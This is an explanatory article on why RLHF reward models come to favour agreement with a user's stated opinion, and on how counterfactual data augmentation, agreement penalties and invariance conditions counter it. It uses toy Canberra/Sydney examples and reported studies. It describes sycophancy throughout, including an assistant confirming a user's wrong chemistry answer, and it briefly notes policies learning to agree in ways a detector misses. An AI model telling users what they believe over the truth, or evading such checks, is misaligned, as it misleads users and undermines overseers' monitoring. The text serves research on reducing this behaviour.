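# Training reward models to ignore a user's stated opinion: counterfactual data augmentation against sycophancy

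## Reward models and how they come to favour agreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of turning a language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a *reward model* (some papers say "preference model") to predict which answer people will choose. They then train the assistant, called the *policy* during training, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model learns from human choices, it learns to favour whatever features of an answer correlate with being chosen, including agreement with the person asking.

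*Sycophancy* is agreeing with a user's view because the user holds it, even when the view is wrong. If a reward model scores answers higher for agreeing with the user, training a policy against it pushes the policy towards sycophancy. *Counterfactual data augmentation* aims to prevent this by changing the training data. A developer takes an example in which the user states an opinion, writes a copy in which the user states the opposite opinion, and keeps the correct answer the same in both, so that the user's opinion no longer predicts which answer is preferred across the enlarged dataset.

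### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

A *preference pair* is a prompt with two responses, one of them marked as preferred. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), people or a language model produce many prompts with two responses each, and human raters choose the response they prefer. The reward model is typically a small network on top of the last layer of a pretrained language model, and it outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that labels can also come from expert raters, other AI systems or programs that check answers.

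The step from choices to scores goes through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests between two items. It gives each item a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. The handbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) rewrites the strength as the exponential of an unbounded score, $p_i=e^{r_i}$. For a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$ this gives

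$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In the notation of *HPS* (2025), a paper on preference alignment, that means minimising the following loss over $m$ pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

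When two responses have equal rewards, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that scores higher by 3 has a 95% chance. The loss on a single pair is 0.69 when the rewards are equal, 0.31 when the preferred response scores higher by 1, and 1.31 when it scores lower by 1.

This formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, and *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Anything that adds equally to both scores cancels out. The user's stated opinion is part of the prompt, which is the same for both responses, so it cannot change the difference by itself, but a response's agreement with that opinion can, because one response may agree with the user while the other does not. If agreeing responses win more often than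 their other qualities explain, the regression puts weight on agreement. The loss has no term for truth, so truth affects training only to the extent that raters reward it.

### A user who thinks the capital is Sydney

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds "I think it's Canberra", "I think it's Sydney", or nothing. The right answer is Canberra in every case.

The wording follows test prompts in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024), in which simulated users suggest an answer but say they are really not sure. Even when suggested this tentatively, a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27% across the five assistants tested. Llama 2 was affected most and GPT-4 least. When asked for the missing element in sodium bicarbonate, GPT-4 correctly named hydrogen, but when the user proposed nitrogen, it told the user that this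 was correct.

In a toy example, a response earns 1 point for being correct and an extra $b$ points for matching the user's opinion, where $b$ is the *agreement weight*. The *margin* is the reward of the correct response minus the reward of the incorrect one. The results for the three prompts with $b=2$ are as follows.

| The user adds | Reward of "Canberra" | Reward of "Sydney" | Margin | Predicted share of raters choosing "Canberra" |
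|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| "I think it's Canberra" | 3 | 0 | 3 | 95% |
| "I think it's Sydney" | 1 | 2 | −1 | 27% |

For a general agreement weight $b$, the correct answer leads by $1$ when the user states no opinion, $1+b$ when the user is right and $1-b$ when the user is wrong. When the user is wrong, any weight above 1 therefore ranks the wrong answer first, and a smaller positive weight narrows the correct answer's lead. A developer who tested this reward model only on users who were right or stated no opinion would see it rank every pair correctly.

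### Optimising against the reward

Developers use the finished reward in two main ways. In reinforcement learning they adjust the policy to earn more reward while a second term holds it near its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective for a prompt $x$ as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

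Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the policy before this stage, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the new distribution over responses has moved from the old one. A larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. Many other papers attach $\beta$ to the KL term itself, and there a larger value means weaker optimisation. If the policy could take any form at all, the best one would be

$$\pi^{*}_{\beta}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)},$$

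where $Z_x(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Practical algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) only approximate this solution.

Suppose the base policy agrees 20% of the time with the user who thinks the capital is Sydney. For this user, the toy reward gives "Sydney" 1 point more than "Canberra", so by the formula, the share of "Sydney" answers rises to 40% at $\beta=1$ and 65% at $\beta=2$. For a user who states no opinion, that 20% share would fall to 8% at $\beta=1$ and 3% at $\beta=2$. The same reward model therefore makes the assistant more accurate when users state no opinion and less accurate when they state a mistaken one.

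In *best-of-N* sampling, the developer samples $N$ responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy's weights. In the example, the developer keeps the wrong answer unless all $N$ samples say "Canberra", so the share of "Sydney" is $1-0.8^N$, or 59% for four samples and 97% for sixteen.

### What human raters reward

Sharma and colleagues tested whether real preference data gives weight to agreement with the user. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness portion of hh-rlhf, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and had GPT-4 judge the two responses in each on 23 features. These included truthfulness, empathy, politeness, concision, an authoritative tone and agreement with the user's beliefs. Each feature took the value +1, 0 or −1, depending on which response had more of it. They then used a Bayesian logistic regression to predict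 the human choice from the 23 values, assuming at the outset that any feature was as likely to hurt a response as to help it.

The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data reaches about 72%, so the short list of features captures most of what the larger model can predict. No single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features when the researchers left out parts of the data or dropped other features, though an authoritative tone was more predictive in some of those variants. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen.

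The regression controls for truthfulness and the other features, so its result suggests that raters give some credit to agreement itself. The result is still a correlation, because nobody edited responses or prompts to test the effect of agreement directly, and some quality outside the list may be correlated with agreement. GPT-4 supplied all the feature labels, and the agreement label does not distinguish between agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong.

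Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) drew that distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model grade how agreeable each response was on a seven-step scale and label whether the user's claim was valid, invalid, contested or of some other kind. In hh-rlhf, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 10.6 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples annotators across five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three.

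Broken down by the user's claim, the picture is less uniform.

| Kind of claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In hh-rlhf, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues analysed, raters favoured agreement with valid factual claims much more than agreement with invalid moral ones. This weakens the simple explanation that annotators just like flattery. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even if raters have good reasons to favour agreement in a dataset full of valid claims, a reward model trained on it may still learn a broader link between agreement and reward. In the Canberra example, such a dataset consists mostly of the table's first two rows, and a positive $b$ fits the second row well. Bhattacharjee and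 colleagues audited only the labels and did not train reward models on them.

### Convincing wrong answers against corrections

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They assembled 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, based on how likely Claude 2 rated each one to be true. In each test, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. The reward model then scores three kinds of reply: a brief correction written by a human, a longer correction that explains the error, and a reply that agrees persuasively. To make the agreeing replies hard to beat, the researchers sampled 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that scored highest under a different preference model.

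The reward model scored the agreeing reply above the brief correction on 95% of the misconceptions. Length and polish probably account for part of this, since the brief corrections gave no further details and the agreeing replies had been heavily selected for quality. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer, and there the agreeing reply usually lost, though it still won 45% of the time on the hardest level.

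Human judges showed a milder version of the same pattern. Five crowd-workers compared each agreeing reply with the explained correction, without internet access or other fact-checking tools. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers had not stated the mistaken beliefs themselves, so a wish to have their own stated views confirmed does not readily explain their errors. A reward model may learn to prefer agreement partly because raters could not tell a persuasive falsehood from the truth.

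Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. For the hardest misconceptions, the team drew 4,096 candidates from a model prompted to be sycophantic and let the reward model pick the best. About 75% of its picks were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always ranked truthful replies first. When the reward model picked from up to 32 ordinary candidates, it *reduced* two forms of sycophancy: giving wrong answers that the user had suggested, and repeating a user's misattribution of a poem. But its picks were consistently more sycophantic than those of the same reward model with a preface added, in which the user asks for truthful responses and the assistant promises them. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, misattributions and feedback slanted towards the user's taste both increased, though sycophancy was already present when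 that stage began. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that most of the sycophancy in three open model families was in place before preference training.

Claude 2 dates from 2023, but a bias towards sycophancy persists in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) report this in *One Bias After Another*, after testing five models, including the leader of the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time.

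### Where the gap comes from: mixed comparisons

If optimisation sometimes raises sycophancy and sometimes lowers it, the direction must depend on something about the reward. Shapira and colleagues show mathematically how rater choices shape the reward, and then how the reward shapes the policy.

They consider prompts that convey a false belief and sort responses by an agreement indicator $A(x,y)$, which is 1 if the response endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. They study the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of agreeing responses minus the average reward of correcting ones, with both averages taken over the base policy's distribution of responses.

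Only *mixed pairs*, which compare an agreeing response with a correcting one, can create such a gap. If every agreeing response scored 5 points higher, the prediction would stay the same for a pair of agreeing responses, because both scores would rise equally, and for a pair of correcting responses, because neither score would change. The prediction would change only for a mixed pair, so only mixed pairs contain information about how agreeing responses should score relative to correcting ones.

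The authors summarise the raters' leaning on mixed pairs in one number. Let $P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)$ be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing response $y_1$ to the correcting response $y_0$, and let $F$ be the function that turns reward differences into probabilities. The *mixed-pair bias statistic* is

$$B_F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\Big[F^{-1}\big(P_x(y_1\succ y_0)\big)\Big],$$

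with $y_1$ drawn from the base policy's agreeing responses and $y_0$ from its corrections. In the Bradley–Terry case $F$ is $\sigma$ and its inverse is the log-odds. So one takes each mixed pair, converts the share of raters who choose the agreeing response into log-odds, and averages. If 73% of raters pick "Sydney" over "Canberra" after the user suggests Sydney, the log-odds are 1, and 1 point is also the lead that a reward model needs in order to predict that share. With unlimited data, and preferences that really follow the model, the statistic equals the mean reward gap.

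Agreeing responses can win most comparisons against corrections and still have a lower average reward, because the average depends on the log-odds of each win, not just the number of wins. If 80% of agreeing responses score 1 point above every correction and the other 20%, perhaps because they are rude or incoherent, score 5 points below, agreeing responses win about 59% of mixed comparisons, but their average reward is 0.2 points lower than that of the corrections. A dataset audit that counts how often the agreeable answer wins, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did, can therefore be misleading about which kind of response has the higher average reward.

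Real preferences do not follow Bradley–Terry exactly, but a weaker result still holds for them. If all probabilities on mixed pairs lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and the fitted model misses them by $\varepsilon$ on average, a positive reward gap is guaranteed only when $B_{BT}(x)$ exceeds $\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$. With $\delta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, that threshold is 0.22, which corresponds to 55.5% of raters favouring agreement on every mixed pair. Below the threshold, the reward gap can be negative even when the statistic is positive. In one constructed example, four responses with inconsistent preferences among them give a statistic of about +0.32 and a reward gap of about −0.07.

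This bias depends on the prompt because it favours whatever the user believes, so it can raise the reward for agreeing with users on opposite sides of the same question. Collecting equal numbers of prompts from both sides does not remove it, because each side's raters may reward agreement with that side.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because it feels more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake and choose what looks right. Based on the second explanation, they conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, but they did not test this. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, fits the conjecture, but it is weak evidence because the three datasets differ in many other ways.

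### When optimisation amplifies agreement

For the second step, hold the reward fixed. Let $g(x,y)$ be any measurable behaviour of a response; for sycophancy, $g$ is 1 when the response endorses a false belief of the user and 0 otherwise. From the closed-form optimum given earlier, Shapira and colleagues derive an exact expression for how much training changes the average of $g$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z_x(\beta)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g(x,y),\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big).$$

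Optimisation increases sycophancy if and only if responses that agree with the user tend to have larger exponential weights than the other responses the base policy already gives. It can only amplify a bias towards agreement that is already in the reward.

When each response either agrees or corrects, the expression becomes easier to read. Write $p_1$ and $p_0$ for the base policy's shares of agreeing and correcting responses, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ for the average of $e^{\beta r}$ within each group. The share of agreeing responses changes by

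$$\frac{p_1\,p_0\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z_x(\beta)}.$$

For the user who suggests Sydney, $p_1=0.2$ and $p_0=0.8$, and at $\beta=1$ the two averages are $m_1=e^2\approx7.39$ and $m_0=e\approx2.72$. The change is about 0.20, which is the rise from 20% to 40% found above. The change also depends on the base policy, through the product $p_1p_0$. If the base policy almost never outputs "Sydney", whatever the user suggests, even a badly biased reward raises the probability of that answer only slightly at moderate $\beta$.

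Under weak optimisation, only the mean rewards matter. The change in sycophancy is approximately $\beta$ times the covariance between $g$ and the reward, which is positive when agreeing responses score higher on average. Under strong optimisation, the highest rewards matter most. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10%, which are exceptionally good explanations, score 5. Agreement has the higher mean, 1 against 0.5, and sycophancy rises at $\beta=0.2$. By $\beta=1$, the rare excellent corrections have enough weight to make sycophancy fall. Best-of-N behaves similarly. The change is $N$ times the covariance between $g$ and $U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the quantile of a response's reward among the base policy's responses, so when $N$ is large the change depends mostly on the highest-ranked responses.

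This helps explain the mixed results with Claude 2. The same reward model can lower sycophancy on some prompts or at some optimisation strengths and raise it on others.

### Measuring the gap in public reward models

To find out how common a positive gap is, Shapira and colleagues scored responses with three openly available reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. The prompts came from the question-answering part of Sharma and colleagues' test set. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, and in others the user challenges the assistant's first answer and asks whether it is sure. The team sampled 128 responses to each prompt, half with an instruction to support the user's stance and half with an instruction to put accuracy first and correct the user.

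The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher for "are you sure?" challenges than for suggested answers. It was similar across the three reward models, so a larger model did not help within this range of sizes.

The team then checked whether the gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N with a policy that had not produced the scored responses. As $N$ increased, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap. Across all prompts, the same policy was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

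This experiment did not train a reward model, and the two groups of responses differ in more than agreement. An instruction to support the user produces a more encouraging and perhaps less hedged style, and the experiment did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Part of the 30 to 40% may therefore reflect a preference for that style. Not every prompt contains a mistake to correct, either. One of the three drawn at random for illustration asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. The best-of-N check is less affected by these problems because its candidates came from a policy without the two opposing instructions. It supports the claimed direction of the effect better than the measurement supports the exact share. On most prompts, the same reward models still scored the correction higher.

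### Penalising agreement instead of changing the data

Once the agreement weight is in the reward, one option is to subtract it. Shapira and colleagues require that training leave the policy no more likely than the base policy to endorse a user's false belief. Among all policies that meet this condition they look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to what unrestricted training would have produced. Exactly one policy qualifies, and ordinary RLHF reaches it with the corrected reward

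$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,A(x,y) \quad \text{on prompts with a false belief},$$

$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

The penalty is zero for prompts where training would not have increased sycophancy anyway. Using a separate $\lambda$ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might generalise poorly, so the paper also derives a version that uses one shared $\lambda$ to keep sycophancy from rising on average.

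In the Canberra example, $\lambda$ is 1 for every $\beta$. The penalty lowers the score of "Sydney" from 2 points to 1, level with "Canberra", so training leaves the policy unchanged, with 20% wrong answers. A penalty of this size keeps the assistant from becoming less accurate with mistaken users but does not improve its accuracy. A reward model with zero agreement weight would score "Canberra" 1 point higher than "Sydney" whatever the user said, and training at $\beta=1$ would reduce wrong answers to 8%. A larger penalty could achieve the same, but the developer would have to know how large to make it, and the formula gives only the smallest penalty that stops the increase.

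During training, the method also requires information on whether the user's belief is false and whether a given response endorses it. The proposed tools for detecting endorsement are a language model judge, a small purpose-built classifier, or a linear probe (a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations). All three make mistakes. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a neutral reply can be hard to distinguish from a soft endorsement. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may also learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

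Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty. The nearest evidence comes from Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, who used a linear probe to find markers of sycophancy inside the reward model and subtracted a penalty for them from the reward. Optimising against the adjusted reward reduced sycophantic behaviour in several open-source models. Fein and colleagues tried a related technique, removing single directions from the activations of their five reward models. This reduced biases concerning length, expressed uncertainty and answer position, but they class sycophancy among the biases that resist such a simple correction. The findings do not directly contradict each other, because one technique adjusts the reward and the other deletes part of the model's representation, but they leave it uncertain how far a linear detector can be trusted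 on newer reward models.

Changing the data moves the work to an earlier stage, when the developer builds the training pairs and still has to know the correct answer to each question. The policy can then be trained without an agreement detector, because the reward model is meant to have no agreement weight left to subtract.

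## What it means for a reward to ignore the user's opinion

Calling an answer sycophantic means claiming that the assistant would have answered differently if the user had believed something else. *SWAY* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy, therefore treats the usual definition as a causal claim. It compares the model's output with what the same model would have produced, given the same content, for a user with the opposite stance. A single conversation doesn't provide that comparison. If a user suggests Canberra and the assistant replies "Canberra", the reply could reflect geography or the suggestion, and we can't tell which without seeing the reply to a user who suggests Sydney.

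A reward model ignores the user's opinion if changing that opinion would not change the model's output. Researchers call this property *counterfactual invariance*.

### The definition

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, introduced the term to formalise a common test of text classifiers. A developer changes a detail that should not matter, for example "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review, and checks whether the predicted sentiment changes. Let $X$ be the input, $Z$ the detail that should not matter, and $X(z)$ the input as it would have been if $Z$ had taken the value $z$ and all else had stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

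$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$, apart from exceptions that have probability zero.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied the definition to reward models. They write $T$ for a prompt and response together, and a reward $r$ is invariant if $r(T(z)) = r(T(z'))$. In their experiments, $Z$ stands for features such as response length. Here, $Z$ is the user's stated opinion, so in the running example $z$ can be "Canberra", "Sydney", "Melbourne" or no opinion at all.

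The condition applies to each example separately. A reward model might raise the score for agreement on geography questions and lower it by the same amount on chemistry questions. Agreement would then make no difference on average, but the reward model would fail the condition on almost every question. Statistical independence between score and opinion is therefore a weaker substitute for invariance. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) describes this independence as one of the only testable implications of invariance.

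Someone also has to decide what belongs in $Z$, and Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to judge which associations are spurious in a given application. Shapira and colleagues count the question "why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?" as conveying a stance, although the user never states one outright. A reward model could be invariant to the sentence "I think it's Sydney" and still give higher scores to answers that agree with the stance implied by a slanted question.

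### Same score, same margin, same ranking

Write $x_z$ for the question about Australia's capital with the stated opinion $z$ added. Read literally, the definition requires the *same score*: $r(x_z,y)=r(x_{z'},y)$ for every response $y$. A weaker condition is the *same margin*, which allows the scores to move as long as they move together:

$$r(x_z,y_1)-r(x_z,y_2)=r(x_{z'},y_1)-r(x_{z'},y_2).$$

The *same ranking* is an even weaker condition. It requires only that the response that scores higher under one opinion also scores higher under the other, by any amount. The same score implies the same margin, and the same margin implies the same ranking. Neither implication holds in reverse, as four invented reward models show.

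| Reward model | Scores of "Canberra" and "Sydney" if the user suggests Canberra | Scores if the user suggests Sydney | The two margins | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | score, margin, ranking |
| B | 1 and 0 | −1 and −2 | 1 and 1 | margin, ranking |
| C | 1.5 and 0 | 1 and 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | ranking |
| D | 2.5 and 0 | 1 and 1.5 | 2.5 and −0.5 | none of them |

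Rankings are the easiest of these to test, and real reward models fail even that test. For each of five reward models, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which the model gave the correct option the highest reward when the user stated no opinion. They then added a suggestion to the user's message. A wrong suggestion would never have won if rankings had been invariant, but it won between 24% of the time, for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, and 63%, for an older DeBERTa-based model.

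The results for correct suggestions show that a bonus for agreement does not explain every failure. On the same questions, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI chose the correct answer 99.6% of the time when the user suggested it, and the wrong answer 58% of the time when the user suggested that. A bonus for agreement would produce this pattern. But the DeBERTa model chose the correct answer only 60% of the time when the user suggested it, although it had ranked the same answer first when the user suggested nothing. A bonus for agreement would have raised the correct answer's score, so the added sentence must have disturbed the scores in some other way. The DeBERTa model performed at chance on at least one of the benchmarks, so it probably ranked some correct answers first by luck, and any edit could change those rankings. Counterfactual invariance rules out this kind of instability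 as well as sycophancy.

A ranking test can also miss a bias. Reward model C puts "Canberra" first for both users, but its lead shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.5 when the user is wrong. If the "Sydney" answer earned an extra 0.8 points for better writing, the margins would be 0.7 and −0.3, and the ranking would flip for the user who is wrong. Responses differ in many ways besides the answer they give, so a reward model would need nearly equal margins for both users to keep every ranking the same across a large and varied set of responses.

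### Why equal margins are enough

Reward model B lowers both scores by 2 points when the user is wrong. This looks like a dependence on the user's opinion, and under the literal definition it is one, but it has no effect on what the policy should learn. Suppose a reward model adds to every score a term $h(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. As shown earlier, such a term cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss. It also cancels in the optimal policy:

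$$\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta (r(x,y)+h(x))}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{base}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{\beta (r(x,y')+h(x))}} = \frac{e^{\beta h(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{e^{\beta h(x)}\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{base}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y')}}.$$

The factor $e^{\beta h(x)}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. Best-of-N is unaffected too, because adding the same number to every candidate's score doesn't change which candidate scores highest.

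Training therefore needs equal margins. Preference pairs can't enforce more than that, because the loss doesn't depend on $h(x)$ and so does nothing to keep it constant. If all scores drop when a user states a wrong opinion, that alone doesn't show sycophancy, and a developer should check the margins.

The prompt-only term can still matter. Reinforcement learning raises each sampled response's probability in proportion to its reward. Adding a constant to all rewards pushes every response up equally, and because the probabilities must add up to 1, these pushes cancel on average. With a limited number of samples they do not cancel exactly, and Rafailov and colleagues note that the resulting noise can make training unstable. Developers reduce it by subtracting a baseline, such as a learned estimate of the prompt's typical reward or the score of a human-written answer. The term also matters when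 a developer filters training data by an absolute cut-off. With reward model B and a cut-off of 0.5, the developer would keep "Canberra" for the user who suggests Canberra and discard it for the user who suggests Sydney.

### Separate weights for correctness and agreement

The toy reward from the previous section gave 1 point for a correct answer. Let that number vary too, so that a response earns $a$ points for being correct and $b$ points for matching the user's opinion. Let $s$ be $+1$ if the user suggests the correct answer, $-1$ if the user suggests the incorrect one and 0 if the user suggests neither. The margin of "Canberra" over "Sydney" is then

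$$M = a + b\,s.$$

With $a=1$ and $b=1.5$, the margin is 1 when the user states no opinion, 2.5 when the user is right and −0.5 when the user is wrong. The last two are reward model D's margins in the table.

The formula also works backwards. If $M_+$ and $M_-$ are the margins for the user who is right and the user who is wrong, then

$$a=\frac{M_+ + M_-}{2}, \qquad b=\frac{M_+ - M_-}{2}.$$

Scoring two responses under two opposite opinions is enough to recover both weights, which here are $(2.5-0.5)/2=1$ and $(2.5+0.5)/2=1.5$. The prompt without an opinion is a check, because its margin should be exactly halfway between the other two. If it is not, as with the DeBERTa model's errors after correct suggestions, something other than a fixed bonus for agreement is affecting the scores.

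The margins are equal only if $b=0$, so a negative $b$ also breaks the condition. With $b=-1.5$, the margin would be 2.5 for the user who is wrong and −0.5 for the user who is right, so the reward model would score contradicting a user who correctly suggests Canberra above agreeing with them. A developer who tested only on mistaken users would see excellent results. A developer could easily cause this by accident when trying to correct sycophancy. If the true agreement weight is 1.5, subtracting a penalty of 1.5 points for agreement removes it, but subtracting 3 points makes $b=-1.5$.

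Fein and colleagues warn that naive corrections for sycophancy may suppress agreement that users ought to get. They found a similar overcorrection for response length. An older reward model favoured long answers, and developers of several newer ones had curated their data to remove that preference. Some of these newer models now penalise length so much that they score a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

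Setting $b$ to zero does not improve $a$. A reward model that scores "Sydney" 1 point above "Canberra" for every user has $a=-1$ and $b=0$, so it is perfectly invariant but wrong. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same point about language models in general: a training objective that requires only consistent answers has trivial solutions, so developers need to combine it with an ordinary objective that refers to correct data or rewards. Opinion flips can train for both invariance and correctness, because both copies of an example keep the correct answer as the preferred one.

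### What invariance gains and what it costs

Suppose users in the training data are right 80% of the time. A reward model that always favoured the user's suggestion would be 80% accurate on that data, but its accuracy would drop to 30% with users who were right only 30% of the time. An invariant reward model cannot use this shortcut. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about how the data arose, the invariant predictor with the lowest loss on the training data also has the lowest loss among invariant predictors after a change in how often users are right.

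This guarantee covers associations that come from a shared cause or from how the data were selected, but not those that arise because raters reward agreement for its own sake. Wang and colleagues represent this last case in their causal diagram of reward modelling with an arrow directly from the irrelevant feature to the human label.

With such raters, an invariant reward model predicts the recorded choices less well than a sycophantic one. If human choices followed reward model D exactly, raters would pick "Canberra" 92% of the time when the user suggested it and 38% of the time when the user suggested Sydney. A reward model that copied both of D's weights would have an average loss of 0.47 on an equal mix of the two prompts. The best invariant reward model has to predict 65% for both, and its loss is 0.65, not much better than the 0.69 of a coin flip. A developer who judges reward models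 by how well they predict the original raters would therefore choose the sycophantic one. An invariant reward model can match the best predictions only if the labels themselves stop following the user's opinion. Some opinions are evidence about the right answer, however, and in those cases $b=0$ is the wrong target.

### Responses that refer to the user

The responses so far have been bare city names, which mean the same thing whatever the user believes. Many real responses refer back to the user's message, so flipping the user's opinion can change what they claim.

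| Response | Meaning if the user suggested Canberra | Meaning if the user suggested Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital is Canberra." | It is Canberra | It is Canberra |
| "Yes, you're right." | It is Canberra | It is Sydney |
| "No, that's a common mistake." | It is not Canberra | It is not Sydney |
| "Yes, you're right, it's Canberra." | It is Canberra | Contradicts itself |

If the response must stay fixed word for word, the same-score condition requires "Yes, you're right" to get the same reward for both users, although it is true for one and false for the other. The weaker conditions fail too, because a reward based purely on truth must reverse its ranking of "Yes, you're right" and "No, that's a common mistake" when the user's opinion flips. A test with fixed wording would count that reversal as an error, and training a reward model to pass it would teach the model to ignore whether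 a confirmation is true.

What should stay constant is the verdict, meaning the answer that a response endorses in its context. The wording that addresses the user may change. Wang and colleagues' notation has room for this, because $T(z)$ covers the prompt and the response together and both can depend on the opinion. Let $y_z^{C}$ be a response that endorses Canberra and suits a user with opinion $z$, and let $y_z^{S}$ do the same for Sydney. The equal-margin condition becomes

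$$r(x_z,y_z^{C})-r(x_z,y_z^{S})=r(x_{z'},y_{z'}^{C})-r(x_{z'},y_{z'}^{S}).$$

For the user who suggests Canberra, this compares "Yes, it's Canberra" with "Actually, it's Sydney". For the user who suggests Sydney, it compares "Actually, it's Canberra" with "Yes, it's Sydney". Pres and colleagues use a similarly loose definition of sycophancy in assistants. They define it as a failure of the invariance $f(g(x))=f(x)$, where $g$ changes only the preference the user reveals, and they require the outputs to be semantically equivalent rather than identical. Comparing verdicts is somewhat clearer, because a strict judge could object that "Yes, it's Canberra" and "Actually, it's Canberra" do not mean quite the same thing.

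Letting the wording vary introduces its own confound. Suppose a reward model does not reward agreement but adds 0.4 points to any response that opens with "Yes". In these comparisons, the response that opens with "Yes" always agrees with the user. With $a=1$, the margins are 1.4 when the user is right and 0.6 when the user is wrong, the same as if the agreement weight were 0.4. To tell the two bonuses apart, a developer can repeat the comparison with neutral wording, such as "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney". This removes any bonus for the word "Yes", so any bonus that remains is for agreement. The distinction matters less for training an assistant, since either bonus increases the reward for agreeing with a mistaken user.

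In Wang and colleagues' own experiment on sycophancy, the irrelevant feature $Z$ is a phrase in the response, "Yes, you are right.", rather than the user's opinion. In all 1,727 examples, a user suggests the *correct* answer and adds that they are not sure. The researchers put the phrase in front of the preferred response with 80% probability and in front of the rejected response otherwise, which made it a predictor of the label. Because the user's suggestion is always correct, the experiment can show whether a reward model has stopped relying on the phrase, but not how the model scores an answer that confirms a mistake.

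### An invariant reward can still leave a sycophantic assistant

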